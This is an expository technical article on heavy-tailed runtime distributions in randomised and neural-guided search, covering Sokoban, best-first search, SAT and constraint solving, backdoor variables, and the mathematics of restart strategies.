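# Left heavy-tailed runtimes in neural-guided best-first search and the reliability of learned planners

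## Best-first search, learned guidance and runtime distributions

A randomised search program has a left heavy-tailed runtime distribution on a problem when most of its attempts fail or take extremely long, but short successful attempts occur often enough to be useful. Feng, Gomes and Selman (2022), in *Left Heavy Tails and the Effectiveness of the Policy and Value Networks*, reported this pattern for a search program guided by a neural network on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. They ran the program 200 times on each level they examined and stopped any attempt that reached 300,000 steps. On some levels, more than 90% of attempts hit that limit, while an occasional attempt found a solution after a short search.

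In a hypothetical level, 192 of 200 attempts reach the step limit without a solution, and the other eight solve it within 2,000 steps. Someone who restarted the program after every 2,000 steps would need about 25 attempts on average, or at most 50,000 steps, even though a single attempt six times that long nearly always fails. Someone who tried the program only once would probably conclude that it couldn't solve the level.

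Here, an *instance* is a single problem, such as one Sokoban level, and a *run* is one attempt by a randomised program to solve it.

### Sokoban

Hiroyuki Imabayashi created Sokoban (Japanese for "warehouse keeper") in 1981. The player moves one cell at a time around a grid of walls and floor, and pushes a box by walking into it if the cell beyond is free. The player cannot pull boxes or push two at once. The level ends when every box is on a goal cell. Solutions to the 90 levels in the standard suite take between 97 and 674 pushes.

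Because the player cannot pull boxes, some pushes cannot be undone. A box pushed into a corner stays there, and two boxes side by side against a wall can block each other. Culberson (1997), in *Sokoban is PSPACE-complete*, calls an arrangement an unrecoverable configuration if no sequence of moves can bring all of its boxes to storage. The more usual term in planning is a *dead end*. A search program that reaches a dead end can continue from other states it has kept. But the player can often go on moving and pushing boxes long after the push that caused it, so a program that does not recognise the dead end may examine an enormous number of arrangements that cannot lead to a solution.

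Culberson also proved that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete. This means that a program can solve any level using memory polynomial in the level's size, and that every other problem solvable within such memory translates efficiently into a Sokoban level. No known method solves all such problems in polynomial time, so practical solvers depend on good guidance.

### Best-first search

Best-first search keeps a list of waiting states, gives each one a score, and always continues from the state with the best score (here, the lowest). In outline:

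1. Put the start state on the waiting list.
2. Take the state with the lowest score off the list. If it is a goal, stop and read off the path that led to it.
3. Otherwise *expand* it: generate every state one move away.
4. Discard any successor that the search has already reached by a route at least as short. Score the rest, add them to the list and return to step 2.

The discarding in step 4 is called *duplicate detection*. Without it, a Sokoban player walking in circles would fill the list with copies of the same few positions.

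The score usually depends on two numbers. The depth *g* is the number of moves from the start to the state, which the program knows. The estimated distance *h* is a guess at the number of moves left. Greedy best-first search scores a state by *h* alone. A\*, which Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968) introduced in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, scores it by *g* + *h*.

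An example graph has six states: Start, A, B, C, D and Goal. Moves lead from Start to A or B, from A to B or C, from B and C to D, and from D to Goal. The estimates *h* are 1 for A, 2 for B, 1.5 for C, 1 for D and 0 for Goal. The estimate for A is much too low, since Goal is three moves away.

| Expansion | Greedy expands | Then waiting, by *h* | A\* expands | Then waiting, by *g* + *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
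| 1 | Start | A 1, B 2 | Start | A 2, B 3 |
| 2 | A | C 1.5, B 2 | A | B 3, C 3.5 |
| 3 | C | D 1, B 2 | B | D 3, C 3.5 |
| 4 | D | Goal 0, B 2 | D | Goal 3, C 3.5 |

Both searches expand A because its estimate is misleadingly low. This generates B a second time, at depth two, and duplicate detection discards the copy because B is already in the queue at depth one. The searches differ at the third expansion. Greedy search expands C because its estimate of 1.5 is lower than B's estimate of 2, and this leads to a solution of four moves. A\* also counts the moves taken to reach each node, two for C and one for B, so it expands B and finds the solution of three moves.

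Hart, Nilsson and Raphael proved that A\* returns a cheapest path whenever *h* never exceeds the true remaining cost, a condition this graph meets. In their example of road travel between cities, *h* is the airline distance. Greedy search has no such guarantee, but *GONDOR to the Rescue* (Vernik, Tuisov and Shleyfman, 2026) describes it as the de facto standard of the past two decades for getting a plan quickly when any plan will do. The paper also notes that a misleading *h* can make greedy search expand many states that contribute nothing to a solution.

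The small graph shows how much can hang on one estimate. Had *h* been 2.5 at A instead of 1, both searches would have expanded Start, B and D and finished after three expansions instead of four. Now replace C with the entrance to a dead-end region of a million states, all with estimates below 2. With the estimate of 1 at A, greedy search works through the whole million before it returns to B. With 2.5, it still finishes after three expansions. (A\* would leave the region much sooner, because scores rise with depth.)

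### Policy and value networks

When there is no good formula for *h*, a neural network can learn to estimate it from solved instances. A *value network* estimates the remaining distance to the goal from a given state. A *policy network* assigns a probability to each action available in that state, with higher probabilities for actions that look better.

Feng and colleagues' program uses one network for both jobs. The network takes the board as four grids, which mark the player, the boxes, the goal cells, and the cells the player could reach if the boxes were not there. It outputs a probability for each of the four directions of movement and the logarithm of the estimated distance.

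Orseau and Lelis (2021) explain in *Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees* that, in systems such as AlphaGo, the policy guides search locally by favouring a node's most promising children, while the value function ranks paths globally. Suppose the policy gives 0.90 to "up" and shares the remaining 0.10 among the other three directions. These probabilities strongly favour one move from the current state, but they don't indicate whether that state is closer to the goal than another state on the waiting list. A distance estimate allows that comparison. A policy can also rank distant states if the program multiplies the probabilities along each path. Tuero, Buro and Lelis (2025) define a node's probability this way in *Subgoal-Guided Policy Heuristic Search with Learned Subgoals*, so a move with probability 0.9 followed by one with probability 0.5 gives 0.45.

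Both outputs can be wrong. A learned *h* may overestimate the true distance, in which case A\*'s optimality guarantee no longer holds. The policy may assign a probability of 0.01 to the only action that leads to a solution.

### Why one instance can have many runtimes

Researchers in this field usually measure runtime by the number of node expansions, which does not depend on the speed of the machine. Ordinary best-first search is deterministic, so with the same instance, network and tie-breaking rule, it expands the same states in the same order every time. A single instance therefore has a distribution of runtimes only if something in the search varies between runs.

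Tie-breaking alone can change how many states A\* expands. Fukunaga (2026), in *Expansion Counts under Standard A\* Tie-Breaking Strategies on the Final Plateau*, gives a small grid on which A\*, using the same estimates, needs 10 expansions if it breaks the remaining ties in favour of the oldest waiting state and 27 if it favours the newest. In another of Fukunaga's constructions, one state that leads to the goal waits among *M* dead ends, all with equal scores, and the program picks among them at random. The runtime distribution is then uniform from 2 to *M* + 2 expansions, with an average of 2 + *M*/2. With 98 dead ends, a run takes between 2 and 100 expansions, and 51 on average.

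However, ties may be too rare to make much difference, so Cohen and Beck (2018), in *Fat- and Heavy-Tailed Behavior in Satisficing Planning*, disturb the estimates themselves. They add a random number between −*p*·*h*(*s*) and +*p*·*h*(*s*) to each *h*(*s*). With *p* = 0.05, an estimate of 20 becomes a number between 19 and 21, which is enough to reorder states with similar scores while leaving the broad guidance intact. Feng and colleagues randomize the network itself using dropout, which switches off a random selection of its internal channels. They keep dropout active during the search, so the policy and value outputs vary from run to run.

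Once runtimes vary, write *T* for the number of expansions a run needs. The *cumulative distribution* is the probability that a run has finished by a given point, and the *survival function* is the probability that it has not:

$$F(t) = P(T \le t), \qquad S(t) = 1 - F(t) = P(T > t).$$

On the invented level from the opening, eight of 200 runs finish within 2,000 expansions, so the estimates are 0.04 for *F*(2,000) and 0.96 for *S*(2,000). If the user stops every run at 2,000 expansions, the *cutoff* is 2,000 and *F*(2,000) is each run's chance of success, *q*.

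The other 192 runs are *censored*, meaning the experimenter stopped them at 300,000 expansions and knows only that each would have needed more. Feng and colleagues record such runs at the limit, which is convenient but affects any average. On the invented level, the average with capped values is about 288,000 expansions. This is only a lower bound on the true mean, which could be ten million or infinite. Averaging only the successful runs gives 1,200, which describes those runs fairly but is a very poor forecast for the next run. The survival function is less affected. It stays at 0.96 from 2,000 to 300,000 expansions, and there are no data beyond that.

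### Light, right heavy and left heavy tails

The tails of a runtime distribution are its extremes, with very short runs on the left and very long runs on the right. The table illustrates the relevant shapes using three invented instances with 200 runs each, and gives the number of runs still unfinished at each point.

| Shape | 1,000 expansions | 10,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
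| Light-tailed | 181 | 74 | 0 | 0 |
| Right heavy-tailed | 63 | 20 | 6 | 4 |
| Left heavy-tailed | 197 | 192 | 192 | 192 |

In the light-tailed case, runtimes vary, but the probability of a long run falls quickly with its length. The average is 10,000 expansions, half of all runs finish within about 6,900, and hardly any run lasts ten times the average. After seeing a few dozen runs, a user knows roughly what to expect.

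A *right heavy tail* means that most runs are short, but very long ones are common enough to dominate the average. Cohen and Beck use the standard definition, under which the survival function eventually falls as a power of the runtime, *S*(*x*) = *cx*<sup>−*α*</sup> with *c* and *α* positive, which is a straight line on log-log axes. The row in the table uses *S*(*x*) = 10/√*x*. Half the runs on that instance finish within 400 expansions, but the average, with runs capped at 300,000, is about 11,000, slightly more than in the light-tailed case. Raising the cap a hundredfold makes the average roughly ten times larger. The instance is easy for nearly every run, and a few unlucky runs account for most of the expansions.

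With a *left heavy tail*, most runs fail or take extremely long, but short successful runs are common enough to exploit. The left tail is bounded because no run can finish in fewer expansions than its solution has moves. "Heavy" therefore refers to how much probability lies at short runtimes when most of the distribution lies at much longer runtimes or beyond the observed range. Feng and colleagues plot the share of unsolved runs on an instance against the average runtime of the solved ones. As a practical rule, they require that share to be above 90% for a left heavy tail and below 10% for a right heavy tail. The labels therefore depend on the expansion limit. An instance that 95% of runs fail to solve within 300,000 expansions might be labeled differently with a limit of 30 million.

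### Many runs on one instance, or one run on each of many

Everything so far concerns repeated runs on a single instance. Researchers also draw survival curves for a collection of instances, with one run on each. These curves can look the same as those for a single instance but mean something different.

If a deterministic program solves eight of 200 levels within 2,000 expansions and reaches the limit on the other 192, the resulting curve is identical to that of the left heavy-tailed instance in the table. Restarting is all that is needed on the single instance with *q* = 0.04, but it does not help the deterministic program, which would fail on the same 192 levels in the same way. A benchmark score such as "4% of levels solved" is consistent with both situations and with every mixture of them.

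Cohen and Beck measured the two distributions separately. In NoMystery, a planning problem where trucks with limited fuel deliver packages, they ran a search on 1,000 random instances and then made 1,000 randomised runs on one instance. They explain that a wide spread across instances may come from differences between the instances or from the variability of the search itself, and that repeating a randomised search on a fixed instance isolates the second cause. The Sokoban experiments use 200 runs per level for the same purpose.

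## 1993 to 2005: unlucky long runs and the theory of restarts

Researchers first found heavy-tailed runtimes in programs for satisfiability and constraint problems. The heavy tail was on the right, meaning that most runs were short and a few were extremely long. Solving a satisfiability (SAT) problem means setting each variable in a logical formula to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Constraint satisfaction problems are similar, but their variables can take more than two values, such as the time slots in a school timetable.

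A standard method for both is backtrack search. The program picks a variable, gives it a value, works out what follows for the other variables (*propagation*), and picks another variable. When it meets a contradiction, it *backtracks* to an earlier choice and tries a different value. Best-first search can leave an unpromising region at any time, but simple backtrack search stays below a bad early choice until it has ruled out every possibility there. Runtimes in this section are therefore mostly counts of backtracks.

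Gomes, Fernández and colleagues (2005), in *Statistical Regimes Across Constrainedness Regions*, trace the subject to a puzzle from 1994. Problems with few constraints are usually easy, and the hardest ones lie where instances change from almost all solvable to almost all unsolvable. But Hogg and Williams, in graph colouring, and Gent and Walsh, in satisfiability, found a few lightly constrained instances that took longer than any at that transition. Later work showed that renaming the variables often made these instances easy, so the difficulty came from the combination of the instance and the program's search order.

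Running a deterministic program once on each instance cannot separate those two causes. In *Heavy-tailed distributions in combinatorial search*, Gomes, Selman and Crato (1997) studied a randomised program instead. They believed they were the first to find heavy tails in a purely computational setting.

### Ten thousand runs on one instance

Gomes, Selman and colleagues give the fullest account in *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2000). They randomised two of the fastest SAT solvers of the time, Satz and Relsat, and a constraint solver built with the Ilog programming library. Each solver scores the candidate variables and branches on the best one. Exact ties are rare with good scoring rules, so they added a parameter *H*, treated every candidate within *H* percent of the best score as tied, and broke ties at random. If *H* = 10 and the best score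 is 50, the solver picks at random among all candidates scoring 45 or more. It still tracks which values it has tried, so given enough time it will either find a solution or prove that there is none.

Their main example was quasigroup completion, in which the solver must complete a partly filled *N* × *N* grid with *N* symbols so that each symbol appears once in every row and column. They ran the solver 10,000 times on one 11 × 11 grid with 30% of the cells filled. Half of the runs needed at most one backtrack, but 0.5% had not finished after 100,000 backtracks. On a school timetabling instance, 80% of runs finished within 1,000 backtracks, but 5% had not finished after a million.

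The average cost on the quasigroup instance kept jumping as the number of runs grew and never settled, although the median quickly settled at 1. The average depends almost entirely on how extreme the few worst runs are. If 50 runs out of 10,000 each take more than 100,000 backtracks, they alone add at least 500 to the average. One further run of ten million backtracks would add about another 1,000.

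### Power-law tails

Gomes and colleagues modelled these runtimes with the power law that defines a right heavy tail:

$$P(X > x) \sim C x^{-\alpha}, \qquad C > 0,\; 0 < \alpha < 2.$$

The smaller *α* is, the more slowly the probability of a long run falls. The mean equals the area under the survival function, and the area under *x*<sup>−*α*</sup> is finite only if *α* > 1. The variance is finite only if *α* > 2, so when *α* is between 1 and 2, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite.

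To estimate *α*, they looked at roughly the longest 30% of runs. They stopped most experiments at a million backtracks, so they had to adapt a standard estimator to include censored runs. If *r* completed runs are longer than a threshold *x*<sub>0</sub>, and *u* runs are censored, their estimator amounts to

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{r}{\sum_{i=1}^{r} \ln(x_i/x_0) + u \ln(x_{\max}/x_0)}.$$

A censored run thus counts in the sum as if it were as long as the longest completed run, *x*<sub>max</sub>. Dropping the censored runs would make the tail look lighter than it is.

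All of their estimates were below 1. The last column of this table converts each estimate into the proportion of unfinished runs that would still be unfinished after ten times as many backtracks.

| Instance | Estimated *α* | Still unfinished after ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Quasigroup, order 11, 30% filled | 0.466 | 34% |
| Quasigroup, order 15, 30% filled | 0.319 | 48% |
| Quasigroup, order 15, 40% filled | 0.153 | 70% |
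| Quasigroup, order 30, 55% filled | 0.392 | 41% |
| School timetabling | 0.219 | 60% |
| Logistics planning, Satz | 0.360 | 44% |
| Logistics planning, Relsat | 0.670 | 21% |
| Register allocation | 0.102 | 79% |

On the register allocation instance, then, making an unlucky run ten times longer rescues it only about one time in five.

The mean runtime of these programs can't literally be infinite, because a complete search has only finitely many combinations to try. The power law must therefore eventually break down. Gomes and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the limit is exponential in the size of the problem, so runs rarely get near it in practice. Williams (2013) recalls in *Substructure in SAT* that researchers did not all agree that the distributions were truly heavy-tailed, but did agree that quick restarts worked remarkably well.

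The tails were also not universal. Gomes and colleagues found none on unsolvable instances, where a solver has to rule out every possibility and no lucky choice can end the search early. They found none with Walksat, a program that starts from a random assignment and repeatedly changes single values, even on the logistics instance that gave Satz a heavy tail. (In the same paper they reported unusually many short runs on some harder instances, an early hint of left heavy tails.)

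### The imbalanced tree model

In *Formal models of heavy-tailed behavior in combinatorial search*, Chen, Gomes and Selman (2001) used abstract search trees to show how backtracking can produce a power law. In the simplest version, an instance has one special variable, and the rest is easy once the solver has set it. Each time the solver chooses a variable, it picks the special one with probability 1 − *p*. Each variable it picks before the special one multiplies the work by *b*, because the solver may have to repeat the search below each of that variable's values. The tree is imbalanced because one branch at each level finishes almost immediately, while the other leads to a region that takes *b* times as much work to search.

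If the solver makes *i* wrong picks before the right one, the cost is *b*<sup>*i*</sup>:

$$P(T = b^i) = (1-p)\,p^i, \qquad i = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$$

A run costs at least *b*<sup>*k*</sup> if its first *k* picks are all wrong, which has probability *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. Writing *x* = *b*<sup>*k*</sup>, so that *k* = log<sub>*b*</sub> *x*, gives

$$P(T \ge x) = p^{\log_b x} = x^{-\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \log_b(1/p).$$

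The probability of a run of bad luck falls exponentially with its length, but the cost rises exponentially, and together they make a power law. The mean is

$$E[T] = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} (1-p)(pb)^i,$$

which is (1 − *p*)/(1 − *pb*) if *p* < 1/*b*, and infinite if *p* ≥ 1/*b*.

With *b* = 2 and *p* = 0.6, a run takes 1 step with probability 0.4, 2 steps with probability 0.24 and 4 steps with probability 0.144. The median is 2 steps, but 0.6% of runs take at least 1,024 steps, and about one in 27,000 takes more than a million. The contributions to the mean are 0.4, 0.48, 0.576 and so on, each 1.2 times the last, so the mean is infinite. Here *α* = log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.6) ≈ 0.74. If the heuristic improves slightly, so that *p* = 0.4, the mean falls to 3 steps, but the variance is still infinite because *α* is about 1.32.

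In their 2005 experiments, Gomes and colleagues tested this mechanism against actual searches. They generated small random constraint problems, ran randomised backtracking at least 10,000 times on each instance without a cutoff, and recorded the depth of every subtree that contained no solution. On one instance, each extra level of depth multiplied the probability of meeting such a subtree by about 0.66 and the work of searching it by 4.83. With those values for *p* and *b*, the formula gives *α* = 0.26, close to the 0.27 measured from the runtimes. On another instance, the formula gives 0.439 and the measured value was 0.443. This is good evidence for the mechanism, at least on problems small enough to run to completion.

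In the same experiments, the heavy tails disappeared as the constraints tightened. On problems with 17 variables of eight values each, the tail was heavy when constraints ruled out about 7% of value pairs, but no longer heavy at around 9%. Beyond that, nearly every run was long and the spread between runs shrank. More effective solvers still had heavy tails on more tightly constrained problems. So a heavy right tail tends to appear on instances that a solver could handle quickly if it avoided a few bad choices, rather than on instances that are uniformly hard for it.

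### Backdoors

Real problems don't usually have a single special variable, but they may have a small set of them. Williams, Gomes and Selman, in *Backdoors To Typical Case Complexity* (2003), called such a set a *backdoor*. They defined it using a *sub-solver*, a polynomial-time procedure, such as propagation, that either solves a simplified problem correctly or gives up. A set of variables is a backdoor if some assignment of values to it leaves a problem for which the sub-solver finds a solution. It is a *strong backdoor* if, for every assignment, the sub-solver either finds a solution or proves that there is none. Strong backdoors can therefore also help with unsolvable instances.

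They modified a randomised version of Satz to record how few variables it had to set before propagation could solve the rest of the problem. These counts are upper bounds on the size of the smallest backdoor, since the search may have missed a smaller one.

| Instance | Variables | Smallest backdoor found |
|---|---|---|
| Logistics planning | 6,783 | 12 |
| Circuit synthesis (3-bit adder) | 8,704 | 53 |
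| `pipe_01` | 7,736 | 23 |
| Quasigroup, order 30 | 1,235 | 14 |
| Quasigroup, order 35 | 1,597 | 15 |

A program given the 12 backdoor variables of the logistics instance would have at most 2<sup>12</sup> = 4,096 assignments to try. But the solver has to find those variables itself, and there are about 2 × 10<sup>37</sup> ways to choose 12 variables out of 6,783. It needs a heuristic that tends to pick backdoor variables and a way to recover when the heuristic fails.

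Williams and colleagues proved that restarts can provide that way out. Suppose the heuristic picks a backdoor variable with probability at least 1/*h* each time, and each variable has *d* possible values. A run then picks all *k* backdoor variables in a row, and gives them the right values, with probability at least 1/(*hd*)<sup>*k*</sup>. If *h* = *d* = 2 and the backdoor contains log<sub>2</sub> *n* of the *n* variables, this is 1/*n*<sup>2</sup>. With 1,000 variables, about one short run in a million would succeed, but the number of runs needed grows only with the square of the number of variables. More generally, if the backdoor's size is proportional to log *n* and the heuristic has a constant chance of success, there is a restart strategy that takes polynomial time.

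They also proved that, with such a heuristic, a small enough backdoor puts a power-law lower bound on the runtime distribution. A small backdoor can therefore account for both the very short runs and the heavy tail, but a problem may not have one. Gomes and Walsh (2006), in *Randomness and Structure*, report that backdoors in random 3-SAT, where each clause contains three randomly chosen variables, seem to need about 30% of the variables. They suggest that this may be why backtracking solvers had made little progress on hard random formulas.

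### The cost of a fixed cutoff

Suppose a user stops every run at a cutoff *c* and begins again with new random choices. Each run succeeds with probability *q* = *F*(*c*), independently of the others, so the user needs 1/*q* runs on average. On average (1 − *q*)/*q* of them fail, at a cost of *c* each, and one succeeds. The expected total cost is

$$E_c = \frac{1-q}{q}\,c + E[T \mid T \le c] = \frac{E[\min(T,c)]}{F(c)}.$$

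With a cutoff of 2,000 expansions on the invented left heavy-tailed level from the previous section, the user expects 24 failures at 2,000 expansions each and one success at 1,200, for a total of 49,200. The earlier figure of 50,000 is the upper bound *c*/*q*, which can be calculated without knowing the average successful runtime.

Restarts also remove the heavy right tail. A search that is still running after *s* steps must have had ⌊*s*/*c*⌋ failed runs, which happens with probability at most (1 − *q*)<sup>⌊*s*/*c*⌋</sup>, and this bound falls exponentially. Gomes and colleagues showed the effect on a 20 × 20 quasigroup with 5% of its cells filled. Without restarts, about 70% of runs had failed after 300 backtracks. With a restart every four backtracks, the failure rate after 300 backtracks in total was about 0.01%. These figures imply that each of the 75 short runs had about a 12% chance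 of success.

If *c* is too small, almost no run can finish. If it is too large, failed runs waste time. For a smooth distribution with density *f*, setting the derivative of *E*<sub>*c*</sub> to zero gives a condition that any optimal cutoff must satisfy, unless it lies at one end of the range:

$$\frac{f(c)}{1 - F(c)} = \frac{1}{E_c}.$$

The left side is the success rate at time *c* of a run that has lasted that long, and the right side is the average success rate under the restart strategy. It is best to abandon a run when its success rate falls to that average.

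Gomes and colleagues measured the effect of the cutoff on a large logistics instance, which involved moving packages by truck and plane:

| Cutoff (backtracks) | Runs that succeed | Mean total cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.003% | 148,000 |
| 8 | 0.16% | 5,500 |
| 16 | 0.9% | 1,860 |
| 32 | 1.4% | 2,400 |
| 250 | 1.8% | 13,500 |
| 128,000 | 32% | 308,000 |

With the best cutoff, 16, less than 1% of runs succeed. Raising the cutoff to 250 doubles the chance of success, but each failure then takes about 16 times as much search. Restarts cut the running time on this instance from 108 minutes with the original deterministic Satz to an average of 95 seconds. On a circuit synthesis problem that deterministic Satz had not solved in 24 hours, the average with restarts was 165 seconds. On a planning problem about stacking blocks, where the researchers saw no sign of a heavy tail, restarts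 only reduced the time from 30 minutes to 23.

### Restarting without knowing the distribution

Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman proved in 1993 that if the user knows the whole runtime distribution, no restart strategy has a lower expected runtime than restarting at the best fixed cutoff. A failed run leaves the user where they began, so the cutoff that was best at the start is still best. But users don't usually know the distribution for a new instance, and the logistics figures show how much time a bad guess can waste.

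For this case they proposed a *universal* sequence of cutoffs:

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, …

The same seven cutoffs then repeat, followed by a cutoff of 8. Whenever the program has completed two runs of the same length, it next makes one run of twice that length. This sequence spreads effort evenly over the different lengths. Its first seven runs are four of length 1, two of length 2 and one of length 4, so each length gets four steps. After 2<sup>*k*</sup> − 1 runs, the program has spent 2<sup>*k*−1</sup> steps on each of *k* lengths. One of those lengths is within a factor of two of the best cutoff, and it has received 1/*k* of the total effort. Since *k* grows with the logarithm of the total effort, so does the slowdown from not knowing the best cutoff. If the best fixed cutoff has expected running time *ℓ*, the universal sequence has expected running time *O*(*ℓ* log *ℓ*) for every possible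 distribution. Luby and colleagues also proved that no strategy can improve on this logarithmic factor for all distributions.

On the invented left heavy-tailed level, a user needs about 25 runs of at least 2,000 expansions. The 25th run of length 2,048 or more in the universal sequence ends after about 414,000 expansions, roughly eight times the 49,200 that a user with the right cutoff would expect. (A few of the shorter runs would succeed too, so the real penalty is slightly smaller.)

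That penalty matters in practice. Gomes and colleagues found that the universal sequence often took too long to reach useful cutoffs, and preferred to find a good cutoff by trial and error, starting low. They also mention a strategy by Walsh that multiplies the cutoff by a constant factor each time. *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts* (Lorenz, 2017) still describes the universal sequence as more common than fixed cutoffs, because it requires no prior knowledge. *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025) applies restart theory beyond logic problems, to algorithms that plan movements by random sampling.

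### When restarts help

Restarts help if some cutoff *c* gives *E*<sub>*c*</sub> < *E*[*T*]. An earlier test by van Moorsel and Wolter compares a fresh run with one already under way. If the mean is finite, restarts help exactly when there is some time *t* for which

$$E[T] < E[T - t \mid T > t].$$

The right side is the expected remaining runtime of a run that has not finished by *t*. In the imbalanced tree with *b* = 2 and *p* = 0.4, a fresh run takes 3 steps on average. A run that has not finished after 4 steps needs another 20 on average, and one that has not finished after 64 needs another 320. Restarting is better because the expected remaining runtime grows the longer a run goes on.

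Lorenz gives a test that also works when the mean is infinite. Let *Q*(*u*) be the runtime within which a fraction *u* of runs finish, and *L*(*u*) the share of total runtime that the shortest fraction *u* of runs accounts for. Economists use the same curve to measure inequality of income. When the mean is finite, restarts help if and only if some *u* below 1 satisfies

$$(1-u)\,\frac{Q(u)}{E[T]} + L(u) < u.$$

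This is the condition *E*<sub>*c*</sub> < *E*[*T*] written in terms of *u*, with *c* = *Q*(*u*). When the mean is infinite, any cutoff with a positive chance of success helps. Lorenz also shows that restarts help whenever the median is less than half the mean, because a cutoff at the median gives an expected runtime of at most twice the median. On the 11 × 11 quasigroup, the median was 1 backtrack and the average at least 500, so restarting after one backtrack would reduce the expected number of backtracks to 2 or less (not counting the work of starting each run).

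When runtimes follow an exponential distribution, every cutoff gives the same expected number of expansions. The light-tailed instance in the previous section was exponential with a mean of 10,000 expansions. With a cutoff of 1,000, each run succeeds with probability 0.095. The user expects 9.51 failures, taking 9,508 expansions, and then a success taking 492, for a total of 10,000. With a cutoff at the median of 6,931, the user expects one failure and then a success taking 3,069, again for a total of 10,000. However long a run has lasted, it still needs another 10,000 expansions on average, the same as a new run, so restarting doesn't change the expected total.

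The next table gives the expected total number of expansions for the three invented instances from the previous section.

| Cutoff | Light-tailed (exponential) | Right heavy-tailed | Left heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 779 | about 66,000 |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 1,023 | 49,200 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,111 | 241,200 |
| 300,000 | 10,000 | 11,056 | 7,201,200 |

Restarts can also slow a search down. In Fukunaga's example with 98 dead ends, a run takes 51 expansions on average. An unfinished run has already eliminated some of the dead ends, and a restart loses that progress, so a cutoff of 51 expansions raises the expected total to about 76.

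Between these cases, the benefit depends on the spread. Lorenz proves that restarts can always help when the logarithm of the runtime has a normal distribution, but the gain is negligible until the standard deviation of that logarithm reaches about 0.8. At 0.7, a poorly chosen cutoff increases the expected runtime, so Lorenz advises against restarts when the estimated spread is low. Lorenz and Wörz extend the proof to all long-tailed distributions in *Towards an Understanding of Long-Tailed Runtimes of SLS Algorithms* (2022). A distribution is long-tailed if a run that has already lasted long enough will almost certainly continue for any fixed number of further steps.

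These tests require some knowledge of the mean, which may be unknown when runs are censored. On the left heavy-tailed level, however, the lower bound on the mean of about 288,000 expansions is enough. If the estimated success rate is right, restarting every 2,000 expansions takes an average of 49,200, so restarts help however long the censored runs would have taken.

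## 2000 to 2018: hard instances before neural guidance

The heavy right tails observed in the 1990s appeared mostly on instances that most runs solved easily. On harder instances, a typical run was very long but, surprisingly, a few were very short. Researchers in constraint solving, statistical physics and planning studied hard instances before neural networks guided the search. Their results are relevant to a claim by Feng and colleagues that nobody had observed left heavy tails before 2022.

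### Short runs on hard scheduling problems

Gomes, Selman and Kautz (1998), in *Boosting Combinatorial Search Through Randomization*, already described heavy tails to the left of the median. One of their problems was a sports timetable in which every team plays every other team once, each team plays once a week, and no team plays more than twice in the same time slot over the season. For 16 teams, which play 120 matches, they estimated that the median run took about two million backtracks, but several runs took fewer than 200. For 18 teams, they stopped each run at 500,000 backtracks, which took about an hour, and found a solution after 20 tries.

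Gomes and colleagues gave more figures in their 2000 paper. The last column of this table shows how common short runs would be if runtimes were exponentially distributed with the same share of long runs. This is a useful baseline because restarts make no difference to an exponential distribution.

| Instance | Long runs | Short runs observed | Short runs if exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timetable, 14 teams | 70% over 25,000 backtracks | about 1% under 650 | 0.9% |
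| Timetable, 16 teams | half over 2,000,000 | about 1% under 10,000 | 0.35% |
| Logistics planning | 70% over 100,000 | about 2% at 200 or fewer | 0.07% |

Short runs on the 14-team timetable are no more common than the exponential baseline predicts. They are about three times as common as predicted on the 16-team timetable, and nearly thirty times as common on the logistics instance.

The gains from restarts follow the same order. On the logistics instance, the best cutoff cut the mean cost by a factor of about 165 compared with the longest cutoff tested. On the 16-team timetable, the gain was much smaller:

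| Cutoff (backtracks) | Runs that fail | Mean total cost (backtracks) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 99.99% | 2.2 million |
| 5,000 | 99.7% | 1.5 million |
| 10,000 | 99.1% | 1.1 million |
| 50,000 | 93% | 0.7 million |
| 100,000 | 94% | 1.6 million |
| 250,000 | 79% | 1.2 million |
| 1,000,000 | 61% | 2.5 million |

These estimates are noisy, since the table shows a lower chance of success at 100,000 backtracks than at 50,000, and a longer cutoff can't have that effect. Still, restarts solved the 16-team timetable in 1.4 hours, after the deterministic solver had failed to solve it in 24, and the 18-team timetable in about 22 hours, after the deterministic solver had failed in 48. On a harder version of the circuit synthesis problem, restarts took 17 minutes, while deterministic Satz had failed in 24 hours. The gain was smaller on the 14-team timetable, where the solving time fell from 411 seconds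 to 250.

Gomes and colleagues also used the left-hand tail to explain why n processors sometimes solve a problem more than n times as fast as one. Suppose 50 processors each run the logistics solver for up to 200 backtracks. If each run has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%, and together they use at most 10,000 backtracks. A single run with no cutoff has a 70% chance of needing more than 100,000 backtracks. The runs can't be too short, though, because the solver never succeeded on this instance with a cutoff of two backtracks. Repeatedly guessing a path without correcting mistakes would therefore not have worked.

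### What counts as a heavy left tail

In the 1998 paper, Gomes and colleagues used "heavy" on the left to mean that the success rate grows only polynomially with the number of backtracks. In symbols, *F*(*x*) ≈ *Cx*<sup>*β*</sup> over the short runtimes, with *C* and *β* positive. They conjectured that *β* is below 1 on hard combinatorial problems, which would favour short runs. When successes are rare, the expected cost with a cutoff *c* is about

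$$\frac{c}{F(c)} = \frac{c^{\,1-\beta}}{C}.$$

If *β* = 0.5, reducing the cutoff to a quarter of its length halves the chance of success, so the expected total runtime also halves. If *β* = 2, the same change divides the chance of success by 16 and quadruples the expected total runtime. The power law must fail below some minimum runtime, because no run can succeed instantly.

Hoos (1999), in *Heavy-Tailed Behaviour in Randomised Systematic Search Algorithms for SAT?*, objected to this use of the term. Hoos quoted a version of the 2000 paper that claimed heavy tails on the left without formally defining them, and pointed out that even an exponential distribution has a heavy left tail under the natural power-law definition. If its mean is *m*, then *F*(*x*) = 1 − *e*<sup>−*x*/*m*</sup> ≈ *x*/*m* for small *x*, a power law with *β* = 1. The Weibull distribution, a standard model of equipment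 lifetimes, can have any positive *β*. A straight line at the left of a log-log plot is therefore not evidence of anything unusual.

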